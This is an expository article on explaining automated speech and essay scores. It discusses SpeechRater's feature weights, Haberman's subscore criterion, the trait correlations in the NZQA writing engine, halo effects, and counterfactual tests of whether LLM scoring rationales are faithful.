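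A counterfactual test can measure how much recognition errors changed a particular score. A person corrects the transcript, the engine recomputes the features from the same audio, and the difference in the score is the effect of the errors. Bamdev and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Tao and others that varied the error rate and measured how far agreement with human scores fell. Those results help in choosing a recogniser, but a learner can't tell from an average loss of agreement whether recognition errors lowered their own score.

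### SpeechRater's features and their weights

ETS began using its speech-scoring engine, SpeechRater, in 2006. An early paper, *A three-stage approach to the automated scoring of spontaneous spoken responses*, judged it good enough for TOEFL practice tests but acknowledged that its scores needed to agree more closely with raters' scores and that it covered too little of speaking proficiency. *Automated Scoring of Nonnative Speech Using the SpeechRater v. 5.0 Engine* (Chen, Zechner and colleagues, 2018) describes the version ETS deployed in 2016, which had features for pronunciation, prosody, vocabulary, grammar, content and discourse, and filters to flag answers it could not score. ETS now also uses SpeechRater in the TOEFL test itself, according to its page *The SpeechRater® Service*.

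Like e-rater, SpeechRater combined its features by linear regression, and its developers had to decide which features to include. In *Feature selection for automated speech scoring*, Loukina, Zechner and colleagues (2015) compared several ways of choosing them at ETS. They started with 75 features and built their models on 9,956 answers to an English test, which raters had scored from 1 to 4, then tested the models on 47,642 answers by other speakers to other prompts.

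Every feature was set up so that a higher value should mean better speech. Yet an ordinary regression on all 75 features gave nearly half of them negative weights. The features overlapped heavily. Speaking rate, for example, appeared both as words per second and as syllables per second. Regression might give words per second a weight of 0.8 and syllables per second a weight of −0.3. These weights would predict scores well enough, but a learner given an itemised explanation would read that speaking faster had both raised and lowered the score.

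To avoid this, Loukina and colleagues used a constrained form of a method called the Lasso. It chooses the weights *w* that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - w_0 - \sum_k w_k x_{ik}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_k w_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0$$

where *y* is the human score and *x* the value of a feature. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on the total weight, which pushes the weights of redundant features to zero, and a larger λ removes more features. The condition on the right rules out negative weights. These are the results on the new speakers:

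| | Features | Positive weights | Correlation with human scores, single answers | Correlation, speaker totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen by an expert** | 12 | 100% | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| **All features** | 75 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| **Constrained Lasso** | 25 | 100% | 0.65 | 0.84 |

Two human raters correlated at 0.62 on single answers, and Loukina and colleagues expected about 0.9 for speaker totals. The constraint therefore cost only 0.02, a small price for weights that someone can explain. Adding up the weights by skill gives the following percentages:

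| | Expert's features | Constrained Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| **Fluency** | 58 | 53 |
| **Pronunciation** | 10 | 15 |
| **Prosody** | 8 | 4 |
| **Grammar** | 16 | 10 |
| **Vocabulary** | 9 | 18 |

Both models depended mostly on fluency, but in one of them vocabulary counted twice as much as in the other, and grammar counted less. A learner with a weak vocabulary and good grammar could get similar scores from the two models but would need different advice to raise each score. As with e-rater's weights, these percentages are only a rough guide, because the features overlap.

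None of the 75 features measured content, although the human raters considered how well speakers developed the topic. Content could therefore affect the machine scores only through qualities that tend to accompany it, such as fluency. Even sensible advice about developing ideas would not have faithfully explained a score from these models.

### What the practice feedback shows

ETS's *About the SpeechRater® Service*, a promotional video from 2019, describes a feedback screen with a total score followed by measures of fluency (speaking rate, sustained speech and pause frequency), pronunciation (repetitions, rhythm and vowels) and vocabulary depth. Listing fluency first fits the 2015 models, but the match is looser elsewhere. The narrator mentions grammar, which made up 10 to 16 per cent of those models, but the description of the screen includes no grammar measure. Repetitions appear under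 pronunciation, although researchers usually count them as part of fluency. A learner told that their pronunciation is weak may therefore practise vowels when the actual problem is that they keep restarting sentences.

As described in the transcript, the screen also doesn't show how much each measure counted. My Speaking Score, a company that offers SpeechRater scores to TOEFL candidates, says in *Scoring TOEFL® Speaking responses* that the details of the calculation are undisclosed. Outsiders can see which features the feedback names, but they can't check the feedback against the weights as they could for e-rater using Attali and Burstein's figures.

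Gu, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Using spoken language technology for generating feedback*, asked test takers and teachers about three kinds of automated feedback for TOEFL preparation: scores for broad skills, for each task and for single linguistic features. The vast majority found all three useful, though teachers were slightly more sceptical. These responses are evidence that the feedback is plausible, but they don't establish that learners understood what the features measured, could change them, or scored higher when they did.

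There is some reason to worry about how learners use such feedback. *Challenges and opportunities for spoken English learning and instruction* (Gong, 2023) examines how SpeechRater affected Chinese learners and cites an earlier concern that candidates would practise accuracy and neglect their ideas because the engine responds to linguistic features. Gong found only two previous studies of speaking tests that touched on such effects and considered the evidence insufficient.

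### Two ways of measuring importance

Bamdev and colleagues used ablation, removing some features and retraining the engine, to try to find out which features mattered. Their best model was a large set of decision trees, which has no simple list of weights. Its average QWK was 0.475, well below the roughly 0.73 between the two human raters, so the study is mainly of interest as an early attempt to explain a speech score.

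Fluency seemed much more important when they added groups of features to a model than when they removed them. In one experiment, they began with content features and added the other groups in turn. For the first prompt, adding fluency raised QWK from 0.183 to 0.481, and the remaining groups together raised it only to 0.520. In the other experiment, they removed one group at a time from the complete model. For the same prompt, removing fluency lowered QWK by just 2.5 per cent, while removing grammar and vocabulary lowered it by 9.4 per cent, the largest drop for any group.

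The results differ because the groups contain much of the same information. The grammar and vocabulary group included total numbers of words, verbs, adverbs and clauses. Someone who speaks quickly for a minute produces more of all of these, so the model could recover much of the lost fluency information from the counts.

The individual correlations with human scores make the overlap easier to see:

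| Feature that grows with the length of the answer | Correlation | Related feature that corrects for length | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total complexity of the words | 0.39 | Average complexity of the words | 0.04 |
| Number of different words | 0.44 | Different words as a share of all words | 0.16 |
| Number of clauses | 0.35 | Clauses per sentence | 0.06 |

A high "vocabulary" value in this engine may mostly mean that the candidate said a lot. Length was only part of the explanation, since a model using only the word count reached an average QWK of about 0.27. But a learner who memorised rare words after hearing that vocabulary had lowered their score might be working on the wrong thing.

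Small differences in these experiments may also be noise. Removing the acoustic features from the complete model leaves the same four groups that the other experiment used in its second-to-last step. For the fifth prompt, the QWK for those four groups was reported as 0.549 in one experiment and can be calculated as about 0.527 in the other. Several of the reported losses are no larger than that difference. Ablation also involves retraining the model each time, so it measures how much information a group adds to the predictions, but cannot establish why the original model gave a particular candidate a B1.

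### Why speaking faster may be bad advice

Bamdev and colleagues also plotted how the predicted score changed with speaking rate. For each rate on the plot, the method, called partial dependence, assigns that rate to every answer, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the predicted scores. It is in effect a counterfactual test of one feature. For the fourth prompt, the average predicted score rose slowly up to about 1.35 words per second, steeply up to about 2.4, and then levelled off.

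A candidate who speaks at 1.6 words per second might conclude that they should talk faster. But speaking rate has two parts:

$$\text{speaking rate} = \text{articulation rate} \times (1 - \text{share of time spent silent})$$

The articulation rate is the number of words per second while the person is actually talking. Imagine a learner who takes 60 seconds to say 100 words and is silent for 20 of them. They can reach 2 words per second in different ways:

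| | Time talking | Time silent | Articulation rate | Speaking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Now** | 40 s | 20 s | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| **With shorter pauses** | 40 s | 10 s | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| **Talking faster** | 30 s | 20 s | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The last two answers have the same speaking rate, but the evidence favours shorter pauses over faster articulation. In Bamdev and colleagues' data, speaking rate correlated with human scores at 0.44 and articulation rate at only 0.21. Uehara found a larger difference in 130 role-plays, each scored by about 80 trained raters. The fluency scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with speech rate including pauses and −0.72 with the share of time spent silent, but articulation rate did not predict them. Rushing could also make the speaker harder for both people and the recogniser to understand.

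"Pause less" is better advice but still crude. Uehara cites research by Nivja de Jong that second-language speakers pause unusually often in the middle of clauses, and that all speakers pause more before rare words. A pause may mean that the speaker is searching for a word. The learner could remove it by practising useful phrases until they come easily, or by filling the gap with empty talk. Both would change the pause feature, but only the practice would improve the learner's English. Uehara also cites research that found pauses within clauses do the most harm to how fluent a speaker sounds, so a learner has little reason to remove pauses between clauses. A feature that counts silence regardless of position doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of pause.

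A feature can help determine a speech score without being useful for learners to practise. To decide whether it is worth practising, we need to know whether learners who improve it through ordinary study also sound better to human listeners. This requires a study that follows the same learners as they practise, with human raters scoring them before and after. Correlations across different speakers are not enough, because fluent speakers differ from hesitant ones in many ways at once.

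### Neural scorers and their written rationales

Neural scorers can add causes of a score that are harder to see. Singla and colleagues built a network that scores each answer partly from its internal representation of the same candidate's other answers, which raised agreement with human raters by an average of 6.9 per cent. This makes sense for estimating someone's ability, but a weak answer to one prompt could then lower the score for another, and feedback that discussed only the second answer would omit that cause.

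Some scorers use a language model that reads a transcript. *Natural Language-based Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using LLMs* (2025) gives the model descriptions of speaking ability written for human raters. A model given only the words has no information about pronunciation, so any comment it makes about intonation is a guess. Uehara added pauses to the transcript, either as overall statistics or as a marker at each silence. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with human fluency scores when it was given the statistics and 0.71 when it was given the markers, a difference well within the margin of error. If such a model comments on where a learner paused, the comment may be accurate, but there is no sign that the pause information improved its scores.

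Speech language models take audio directly as input. *Zero-Shot Speech LLMs for Multi-Aspect Evaluation of L2 Speech* (2026) used one to score learners against a rubric without training it for the task. Models used this way tend to score too generously, which Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026) call a "niceness bias" in *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales*. They trained a model on 2,500 English sentences read aloud by Mandarin speakers. For each new sentence, the model rated accuracy, fluency and prosody, then rated every word and phoneme (a single speech sound), and then wrote a rationale.

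Parikh and colleagues did check the rationales. They used another language model to extract what each rationale said about an aspect, word or phoneme, and correlated this with the scorer's own ratings and with human ones:

| What the rationale mentions | Correlation with the model's own ratings | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, fluency or prosody of the sentence | 0.84 to 0.87 | 0.61 to 0.66 |
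| A particular word | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A particular phoneme | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The rationales were also too positive. When the human rating of accuracy was negative, only 44.5 per cent of the rationales had a negative tone. Learners most need specific comments, and these were the least reliable. In one rationale, the model reported a slight error "in the second letter" of "troops", which suggests that it was working from the spelling it had been given.

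Parikh and colleagues call the agreement in this table "faithfulness", but a rationale can agree with the ratings without identifying what affected the score. The model writes its ratings first, so it can make the rationale agree by describing them. High agreement does rule out an obvious contradiction between the two. Testing whether a mispronounced word lowered the score would require replacing it with a well-pronounced recording and scoring the sentence again, and Parikh and colleagues did not alter the audio.

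*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models that judge the quality of speech recordings rather than a learner's English. The researchers made clips louder without changing anything else. When five models compared each clip with the original, they preferred the version that was 6 decibels louder, with an average preference of 0.578, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The researchers checked rationales from one of these models and found no direct words for loudness. Adding silence and richer wording also affected preferences, but at most a few per cent of the rationales for those changes contained relevant terms. General terms such as "naturalness" and "prosody" were common throughout.

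These results may not carry over to language tests. The loudness effect was much weaker when the models scored clips one at a time, as a test would, and one model gave identical scores to the louder and quieter versions. Huo and colleagues also searched the rationales for particular words, so they could have missed a cause described in other terms. Still, their method is the right one for a scorer like Parikh and colleagues'. Pauses, background noise and single mispronounced words would be good things to alter.

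### What speaking candidates are told in 2026

TOEFL candidates now answer 11 speaking items in about 8 minutes, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2026). They repeat sentences they hear and respond to an interview. Human raters and an AI engine both evaluate the answers, according to Sabancı University's *2026 TOEFL iBT*. Since 21 January 2026, ETS has reported a score from 1 to 6, in half points, for each of the four sections, along with an overall score. Pearson's PTE Academic and the Duolingo English Test also report numerical speaking scores, on scales of 10 to 90 and 10 to 160 respectively.

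A TOEFL section score comes without an explanation, so a candidate who wants one may turn to the published rubric. For an interview answer at level 3, ETS's *Speaking Scoring Guide* (2025) lists limited elaboration, frequent or lengthy pauses, pronunciation that sometimes affects intelligibility, and a limited range of grammar and vocabulary. These describe a typical answer at that level, so a candidate who spoke fluently but elaborated little could get the same 3 as one who elaborated well but paused too often. Candidates also cannot tell from the rubric whether the speech recognition software made an error. *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS* (Ren et al., 2026), published by the rival test IELTS, sets out the rubric and the engine's scoring features for this task separately. A candidate would need both, plus the weights, to work out what had lowered the machine's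 part of the score.

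## Checking whether trait scores are separate judgements

A TOEFL speaking score is a single number, but many large tests also score each trait, and these trait scores are the most common reasons given for scores in large-scale testing. A learner whose essay gets 4 for content and 2 for structure will conclude that poor structure lowered the total. This is arithmetically true if the total is the sum of the trait scores. But the scorer may have formed one overall impression and recorded it under several headings, with small random differences. The 2 would then contain almost no information about structure, and the learner could spend a week on paragraphing without benefit.

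### Haberman's criterion

Testing specialists call a score for one part or aspect of a test a subscore. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2005) proposed guidelines for deciding which subscores are worth reporting. Haberman assumes that each learner has a true score on a trait, which is the average they would get over endlessly many equivalent tests, and that any actual score is the true score plus some luck. Both the trait score and the total score can be used to estimate the true trait score, and Haberman recommends reporting the trait score only if it gives the better estimate.

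The total draws on more evidence than a trait score does, so luck usually makes up less of it. If learners who are good at one trait are nearly always good at the others, the total can be a better guide to how well a learner handles structure than the structure score itself.

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, derive the criterion roughly as follows:

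1. If we know nothing about a learner, our best guess at their true trait score *t* is the average for everyone. The mean squared error of that guess is the variance of *t*.
2. If we know some score *y* and use it to predict *t* by linear regression, the error shrinks to Var(*t*) × (1 − corr²(*t*, *y*)). Knowing *y* therefore removes a share of the error equal to corr²(*t*, *y*).
3. Let *y* be the observed trait score *s*. Luck is unrelated to *t*, so the covariance of *s* and *t* is simply Var(*t*), and the squared correlation is Var(*t*)/Var(*s*). This is the reliability of the trait score, the fraction of its variance that comes from real differences between learners.
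4. Let *y* be the observed total. The share is now the squared correlation between the true trait score and the true total, multiplied by the reliability of the total, because luck in the total weakens the prediction.

The trait score is worth reporting if

$$r_s > \rho^2\, r_x$$

where *r*ₛ is the reliability of the trait score, *r*ₓ the reliability of the total, and *ρ* the correlation between the true trait score and the true total. Suppose that the total has a reliability of 0.90 and the trait score 0.75:

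| True correlation between trait and total | Share of error removed by the total | Share removed by the trait score | Report the trait score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95² × 0.90 = 0.81 | 0.75 | No |
| 0.80 | 0.80² × 0.90 = 0.58 | 0.75 | Yes |

The break-even correlation is √(0.75/0.90), or about 0.91.

### How often subscores pass

Sinharay and colleagues apply the criterion to a test for future primary teachers, with 30 multiple-choice questions in each of four subjects. Mathematics passed, at 0.85 against 0.76 for the total. Language arts narrowly failed (0.71 against 0.72), and social studies (0.67 against 0.74) and science (0.72 against 0.79) failed by more. They describe a candidate who scored 12 in mathematics, against an average of 19.4, but whose total was only slightly below average. Her mathematics score gives an estimate of 13.1 for her true score in the subject, while her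 total gives 18.3. Because mathematics passed, the lower estimate is more trustworthy, and she has good reason to study mathematics.

Subscores from shorter tests are much less trustworthy. Sinharay and colleagues divided the mathematics and science questions into three short tests, each with ten questions per subject. On the first short test, 373 people scored low in mathematics and high in science, so a tutor would probably have told them to work on mathematics. On each of the other two short tests, only about half of them did better in science than in mathematics.

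Such failures are common. Sinharay and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in which 16 of 25 operational tests had no subscore that passed. Simulations in the same study suggested that, to pass, a subscore needs about 20 questions and a true correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85.

The raw correlation between two subscores can be misleading because random error lowers it. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. On a reading test for fifth-graders, vocabulary and comprehension had a raw correlation of only 0.65, which makes them look like distinct skills. Their reliabilities were 0.85 and 0.59, so the estimated true correlation was about 0.92, and neither subscore passed.

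Sinharay and colleagues suggest that testers consider reporting a weighted average of the subscore and the total, which is often more accurate than either. For the candidate who was weak in mathematics, this average is 14.4. It may be the best estimate of her skill, but it is a poorer reason for her total, since part of the "mathematics" score now comes from the total.

### Applying the criterion to essays

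The subscores in these examples come from different questions, so their errors are largely independent. Essay trait scores all come from one text and often from one scorer, so the halo effect can make the traits look more alike than they are.

A machine's reliability is also easy to overstate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had language models score the same essays repeatedly. With random variation in their output minimized, the cheaper models repeated their scores with a consistency of 0.90 to 1.00. If we took 1.00 as the reliability of a trait score, the trait would pass Haberman's criterion almost automatically. But a perfectly consistent model may still make the same mistake about the learner each time.

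A better design uses two pieces of writing by the same person. *Automated Trait Scores for TOEFL Writing Tasks* (Attali and Sinharay, 2015) compared two predictors of an e-rater trait score on one TOEFL task: the same trait score and the total score, both from the other task. If the total score predicts "organisation" better than the organisation score from the other task does, the organisation score is not worth reporting separately.

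ETS's *Modeling Writing Traits in a Formative Essay Corpus*, which analyses 1.37 million submissions to Criterion, reports that many automated trait scores are about as reliable as overall e-rater scores. A trait score as reliable as the total passes the criterion unless the true correlation between them is perfect. However, passing only shows that the trait score contains information of its own, which need not match the trait's label. E-rater's development feature, for example, could pass easily on the length of discourse units alone.

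### New Zealand's national writing scorer

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) uses an automated engine to mark its national literacy writing test, and commissioned an independent review of the engine's performance. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) mainly used data from 32,406 responses to the first test event of 2026. The test had a different form in each of two weeks, with two questions per form, and separate models scored the shorter and longer answers. Human markers and the engine scored each response from 0 to 4 for accuracy, content, language and structure, and the markers didn't see the engine's scores.

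Agreement was high. On individual traits, the engine gave exactly the human mark 79.6 per cent of the time and came within one point 99.8 per cent of the time, with a mean QWK of 0.763. For the total out of 16, QWK was 0.872. Dong and Darr judged the engine fit for continued use, but they also correlated the traits with one another:

| Pair of traits | Human marks | Engine, rounded | Engine, unrounded |
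|---|---|---|---|
| **Content and language** | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| **Content and structure** | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Language and structure** | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| **Accuracy and content** | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| **Accuracy and language** | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| **Accuracy and structure** | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The engine's rounded scores for content, language and structure are close to being a single score. If a human marker gives a learner 3 for content and 2 for structure, the learner has some evidence of a weakness in structure. The engine produces such a gap less often, and when it does, rounding may have enlarged a tiny difference, such as 2.51 against 2.49.

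Accuracy, which covers grammar, spelling and punctuation, is distinct from the other traits in both sets of marks. It was the engine's most distinct trait score, but also the one on which the engine agreed least with people, with a QWK between 0.645 and 0.705.

### Why good agreement did not reveal the overlap

Agreement statistics compare the engine with people on one trait at a time, so they don't test whether the engine can tell traits apart. In one task, markers gave 82 per cent of responses a 3 for language. An engine that gave everyone a 3 would have matched them 82 per cent of the time, not far below the 87 per cent the real engine achieved.

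QWK and correlations are harder to satisfy, because an engine that gave everyone a 3 would score zero on both. But a single overall score can still do well. If three marks vary equally and correlate with each other at *r*, their average correlates with each of them at

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+2r}{3}}$$

The human marks for content, language and structure correlate with one another at about 0.62 on average. An engine that predicted the average of the three marks perfectly, and reported that one number for all three traits, would therefore correlate with each human mark at about 0.86. The real engine's correlations with the human marks on these traits ranged from 0.76 to 0.86. No engine could predict the average perfectly, but the calculation shows that trait-by-trait agreement this high is possible without any separate judgement of the traits.

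### The effects of rounding and sampling

The engine computes scores to two decimal places, and Dong and Darr rounded them to whole numbers to match the human marks. They warn that rounding can artificially lower correlations, but here it raised four of the six correlations, lowered one and left one unchanged.

The likely reason is that most of the engine's scores for content, language and structure lie a little below 3. For example, three essays might have content scores of 2.7, 2.8 and 2.9 and language scores of 2.9, 2.8 and 2.7. The two traits rank the essays in opposite orders, but all six scores round to 3, so rounding removes the disagreement. The rounded scores still reflect the difference between weak, average and strong essays, on which the traits mostly agree. Rounding had a different effect on accuracy and language, perhaps because typical accuracy scores were between 2.3 and 2.5.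 Near 2.5, a trivial difference can decide whether a score rounds to 2 or 3.

The rounded figures are a fairer comparison with human marks and match what a learner would see in a report of whole marks. The unrounded figures are closer to what the engine computed, and they suggest that it distinguishes language from the other two traits to some extent. The correlation between content and structure is 0.90 with or without rounding. Reporting scores to a decimal place might preserve the information lost in rounding, but someone would first have to check that such small differences mean anything.

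The sample is a further complication because NZQA chose scripts that needed checking. About 5,500 had a flag for low confidence or a safety concern, up to 1,000 had very low or very high machine scores, and about 10,000 were near the pass mark. Together they made up about 30 per cent of all scripts.

Each choice can distort the correlations. Among scripts with nearly the same total, a higher mark for content has to come with a lower mark on another trait, so sampling near the pass mark tends to push the correlations down. Adding scripts scored mostly 1s or mostly 4s pushes them up. Selecting by machine score may also affect the machine's correlations more than the human ones. The figures are therefore not estimates for all New Zealand students. A random sample would be better, and Dong and Darr recommend one for future reviews.

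Still, the gap is unlikely to be specific to one sample. It also appeared in the 29,246 responses from the previous event, which NZQA selected differently, using scores from another model and without a group of extreme scores. In those responses, content, language and structure correlated with one another at 0.56 to 0.58 in human marks and 0.82 to 0.89 in the engine's rounded scores.

### Are the human marks closer to the truth?

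A higher correlation in the machine's scores doesn't prove that the machine is failing to separate skills that people can distinguish. Human marks contain more random error, which lowers their correlations. If the true correlation between content and structure were 0.90 and each human mark had a reliability of 0.69, the human marks would correlate at the observed 0.62. An engine with less random error would produce a correlation closer to 0.90, which would correctly reflect the students' skills.

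Double marking could help settle this. If one marker scores content and another scores structure, no single person's overall impression can influence both marks. Researchers could use the agreement between markers on the same trait to correct for random error. NZQA also has two responses from most students, so it could repeat Attali and Sinharay's test of whether the content score on one question predicts the content score on the other better than the total does.

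A one-point gap between the machine scores for content and structure is weak grounds for a learner to choose what to study. Either the two really do go together this closely, so separate scores add little, or the engine isn't separating them well.

Dong and Darr suggest training the engine on more essays with uneven performance, such as those with good ideas in a muddled order, and then checking whether its trait correlations move towards the human ones. Training on such essays is a good idea, but the human correlations are a doubtful target until someone estimates how much error they contain. Uneven essays would also be useful for testing, because an engine that repeats one overall impression will make obvious mistakes on them.

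ACT, the company behind an American college admission test, publishes less on this point. *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) compares the company's engine with human raters on 5,128 essays and four traits: ideas and analysis, development, organisation, and language use. The engine's QWK with the raters was 0.82 to 0.85, slightly higher than the raters' 0.81 to 0.83 with each other. The report gives no correlations between the traits, so these figures can't show whether the engine makes four judgements or one. The engine computes the same 39 features for every trait but can weight them differently for each, so overlap is possible but not inevitable. Adding a table of correlations to the report would take very little work, and testing standards already ask for evidence that separately reported scores are distinct.

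### The halo effect in people and language models

Human trait scores aren't fully separate judgements either, because of the halo effect. Random error makes human marks look more distinct than the skills are, while halo has the opposite effect. Both could have a large influence on a raw correlation of 0.62.

To isolate halo, Sunkavalli used a statistical model that predicts each trait score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the criterion. The residual is the difference between the actual score and the prediction. For example, a rater shows halo if the essays they score higher than predicted for ideas also tend to be the ones they score higher than predicted for style. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between the residuals for different traits.

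Sunkavalli first compared language models scoring Portuguese essays with people scoring English ones, and the models seemed to show more halo on average. The result reversed when models and people scored the same English essays on the same traits:

| | Language models | Two trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| **First set of essays** | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| **Second set of essays** | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

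No language model showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone human on either set. However, the measure is unstable, since the same human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the statistical model to their scores alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the language models. Sunkavalli therefore regards the question as unresolved, which seems right. The study also has a single author and used language models that newer ones have since surpassed.

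Asking a model for each trait in a separate request roughly halved the halo, which is a more useful result for designers. When a model writes all its scores in one answer, earlier scores can influence later ones. Separate requests remove that influence, but each request still includes the whole essay, so a strong overall impression can affect every score. Separate requests also do not show that the model distinguishes the rubric's criteria internally.

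### Human examiners' own reasons

A human examiner's stated reasons may not be faithful, though people who compare them with a machine's rationale often assume they are. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson as evidence that evaluators often can't accurately report the criteria behind their decisions. Researchers can ask raters to think aloud while scoring, which captures some reasons before there is a mark to defend, but raters can only report what they notice about their own thinking.

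Talsania and colleagues studied records of grading rather than raters' accounts of it. They describe 400 records of 10 tutors grading 100 stories by secondary school students, but the degrees of freedom in one of their main analyses imply only 50 stories and 183 gradings. Each tutor scored ten criteria, such as plot, characters and accuracy, for a total out of 40. The tutors also wrote comments and highlighted passages as evidence for particular criteria.

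Talsania and colleagues used these records to calculate a reconstructed score, meant to show how much of the mark the tutor's explanation supports. They then deleted parts of the explanation and recalculated the score. They report that deleting criteria changed it substantially, but deleting highlighted passages had little effect. They suggest that the passages may mainly be justifications the tutor added after deciding on the mark.

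The formula cannot support this conclusion. For each criterion with *n* highlighted passages, it computes

$$p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{marks for the criterion}}{\text{maximum marks for the criterion}}$$

The formula averages a fraction that is the same for every passage, so the result is that same fraction. If a tutor gave 3 marks out of 6 for characters and highlighted four passages, the result is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.5. With three of the passages removed, it is still 0.5/1 = 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the tutor had highlighted passages at random, or had based the whole mark on one of them.

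Deleting every passage has the opposite effect, because the formula then sets the criterion's value to zero. By the same reasoning, passages could seem essential. Talsania and colleagues give figures for deleting criteria but not for deleting passages, so readers can't tell how many passages they removed.

The result for criteria also follows partly from how the reconstructed score is calculated. The score is a weighted sum over the criteria, so deleting one with a large contribution will lower it. Talsania and colleagues used these drops to sort some of the criteria into a high-impact and a low-impact group, and then tested whether deleting the high-impact ones caused larger drops. The drops were about 25 per cent for the high-impact group and less than 1 per cent for the low-impact group, but the researchers had chosen the groups for that difference. Some of their other figures also look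 wrong. They report a standard deviation of 1.00 for a quantity that can only range from 0 to 1, which is impossible.

The records contain some evidence about how tutors explain marks. The numbers of passages tutors highlighted for each criterion accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation in total scores. One group of tutors highlighted an average of 1.68 passages per story for accuracy and the other 0.68, so the evidence a student sees probably depends partly on the tutor's habits. But the counts don't show what the passages contain, and one terrible ending could lower a score more than five awkward sentences.

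Talsania and colleagues acknowledge that their deletions kept the tutors' scores fixed and so can't identify what caused them. To find that out, researchers would have to change the stories. They could take stories that lost marks for a weak opening, rewrite the passages the tutors had highlighted, and give the old and new versions to different tutors who didn't know the purpose. If the marks for the opening rose and those for accuracy stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the highlighted passages mattered and that tutors were judging the two criteria separately. The same experiment is much easier to run with a scoring engine, which can score both versions of every story without the first score affecting the second.

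## Testing written rationales by changing the response

A language model that scores an essay can also write a fluent explanation of the score. Attali and Burstein published e-rater's feature weights, but nobody has published equivalent weights for a language model. To find out whether its explanation is faithful, we need counterfactual tests, in which we change the essay and check whether the score changes as the explanation implies.

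### The tests in order

Suppose a model gives an essay 3 out of 6 and writes that the essay is poorly organised, quoting two sentences from a paragraph that wanders off the topic. An auditor could proceed like this:

1. Change the property that the rationale names. An editor puts the ideas in a sensible order and leaves the wording alone as far as possible. If poor organisation lowered the score, the score should rise.
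2. Change a property that the rationale does not name. The editor returns to the original essay and improves only the vocabulary. If this raises the score just as much, the rationale has left out a cause that mattered as much as the one it gave.
3. Delete the passages that the rationale cites. The score should change more than it does after the loss of other sentences of similar length.
4. Compare each change with the spread of repeated scoring. A language model may give the same essay a 3 on one occasion and a 4 on the next, so some scores will rise whatever the editor does.

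Repeated scores for the same essay can vary by more than a real improvement would change the score. If the scores for an unchanged essay have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the difference between one score before an edit and one after it has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2, or 0.57, even when the edit has no effect. Averaging ten scores for each version reduces this to 0.18.

Developers can turn off most of the randomness, and Sunkavalli found that some models then repeat their scores almost perfectly. A trivial edit could still change an essay's score from a 3 to a 4, so a better baseline for such a model is a set of edits that shouldn't matter, such as changing the name of a person in the essay.

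The auditor also has to keep the scoring prompt fixed. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 psychology essays from three British universities, using 27 versions of the prompt with each model. At one university, the typical error was 5.8 marks out of 100 for the best combination of model and prompt and 10.9 for the worst. Giving every essay the average mark would have produced an error of 7.0. The gap between best and worst is probably somewhat exaggerated, since the researchers picked those combinations using the same essays on which they measured the errors. Even so, a rationale that passes the tests under one prompt needs testing again under another.

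### Counterfactual essays

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, made an early attempt at such tests. They altered English learners' essays in eight ways and compared the scores before and after. GPT-4 Turbo made the changes that required some judgement, such as correcting every error or rewriting the essay in more complex language. Simple programs made the others, such as misspelling words or shuffling sentences.

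The researchers then tested two sorts of scorer. One was a group of BERT-like networks trained on scored essays, and the other was a group of language models, including GPT-4 Turbo itself. These are the average changes in score on ELLIPSE, where scores run from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo had a few scored examples in its prompt:

| Change to the essay | BERT | GPT-4 Turbo | Change detectable from GPT-4 Turbo's feedback |
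|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct all errors** | +0.84 | +0.61 | 72% |
| **Misspell words** | −0.57 | −0.71 | 68% |
| **Break subject-verb agreement** | −0.09 | −0.27 | 48% |
| **Swap words within sentences** | −0.57 | −0.56 | 80% |
| **Make the language more complex** | +0.31 | +0.67 | 100% |
| **Make the language simpler** | −0.11 | −0.09 | 32% |
| **Shuffle sentences within paragraphs** | −0.01 | −0.14 | 40% |
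| **Shuffle sentences across the whole essay** | −0.02 | −0.23 | 20% |

BERT agreed with human raters much better than GPT-4 Turbo did (QWK 0.68 against 0.47). But BERT's scores barely changed when a program shuffled all the sentences in an essay. If a website attached the comment "Your ideas need a clearer order" to a BERT score, the comment would rarely be the real reason for the score, no matter how disorganized the essay was.

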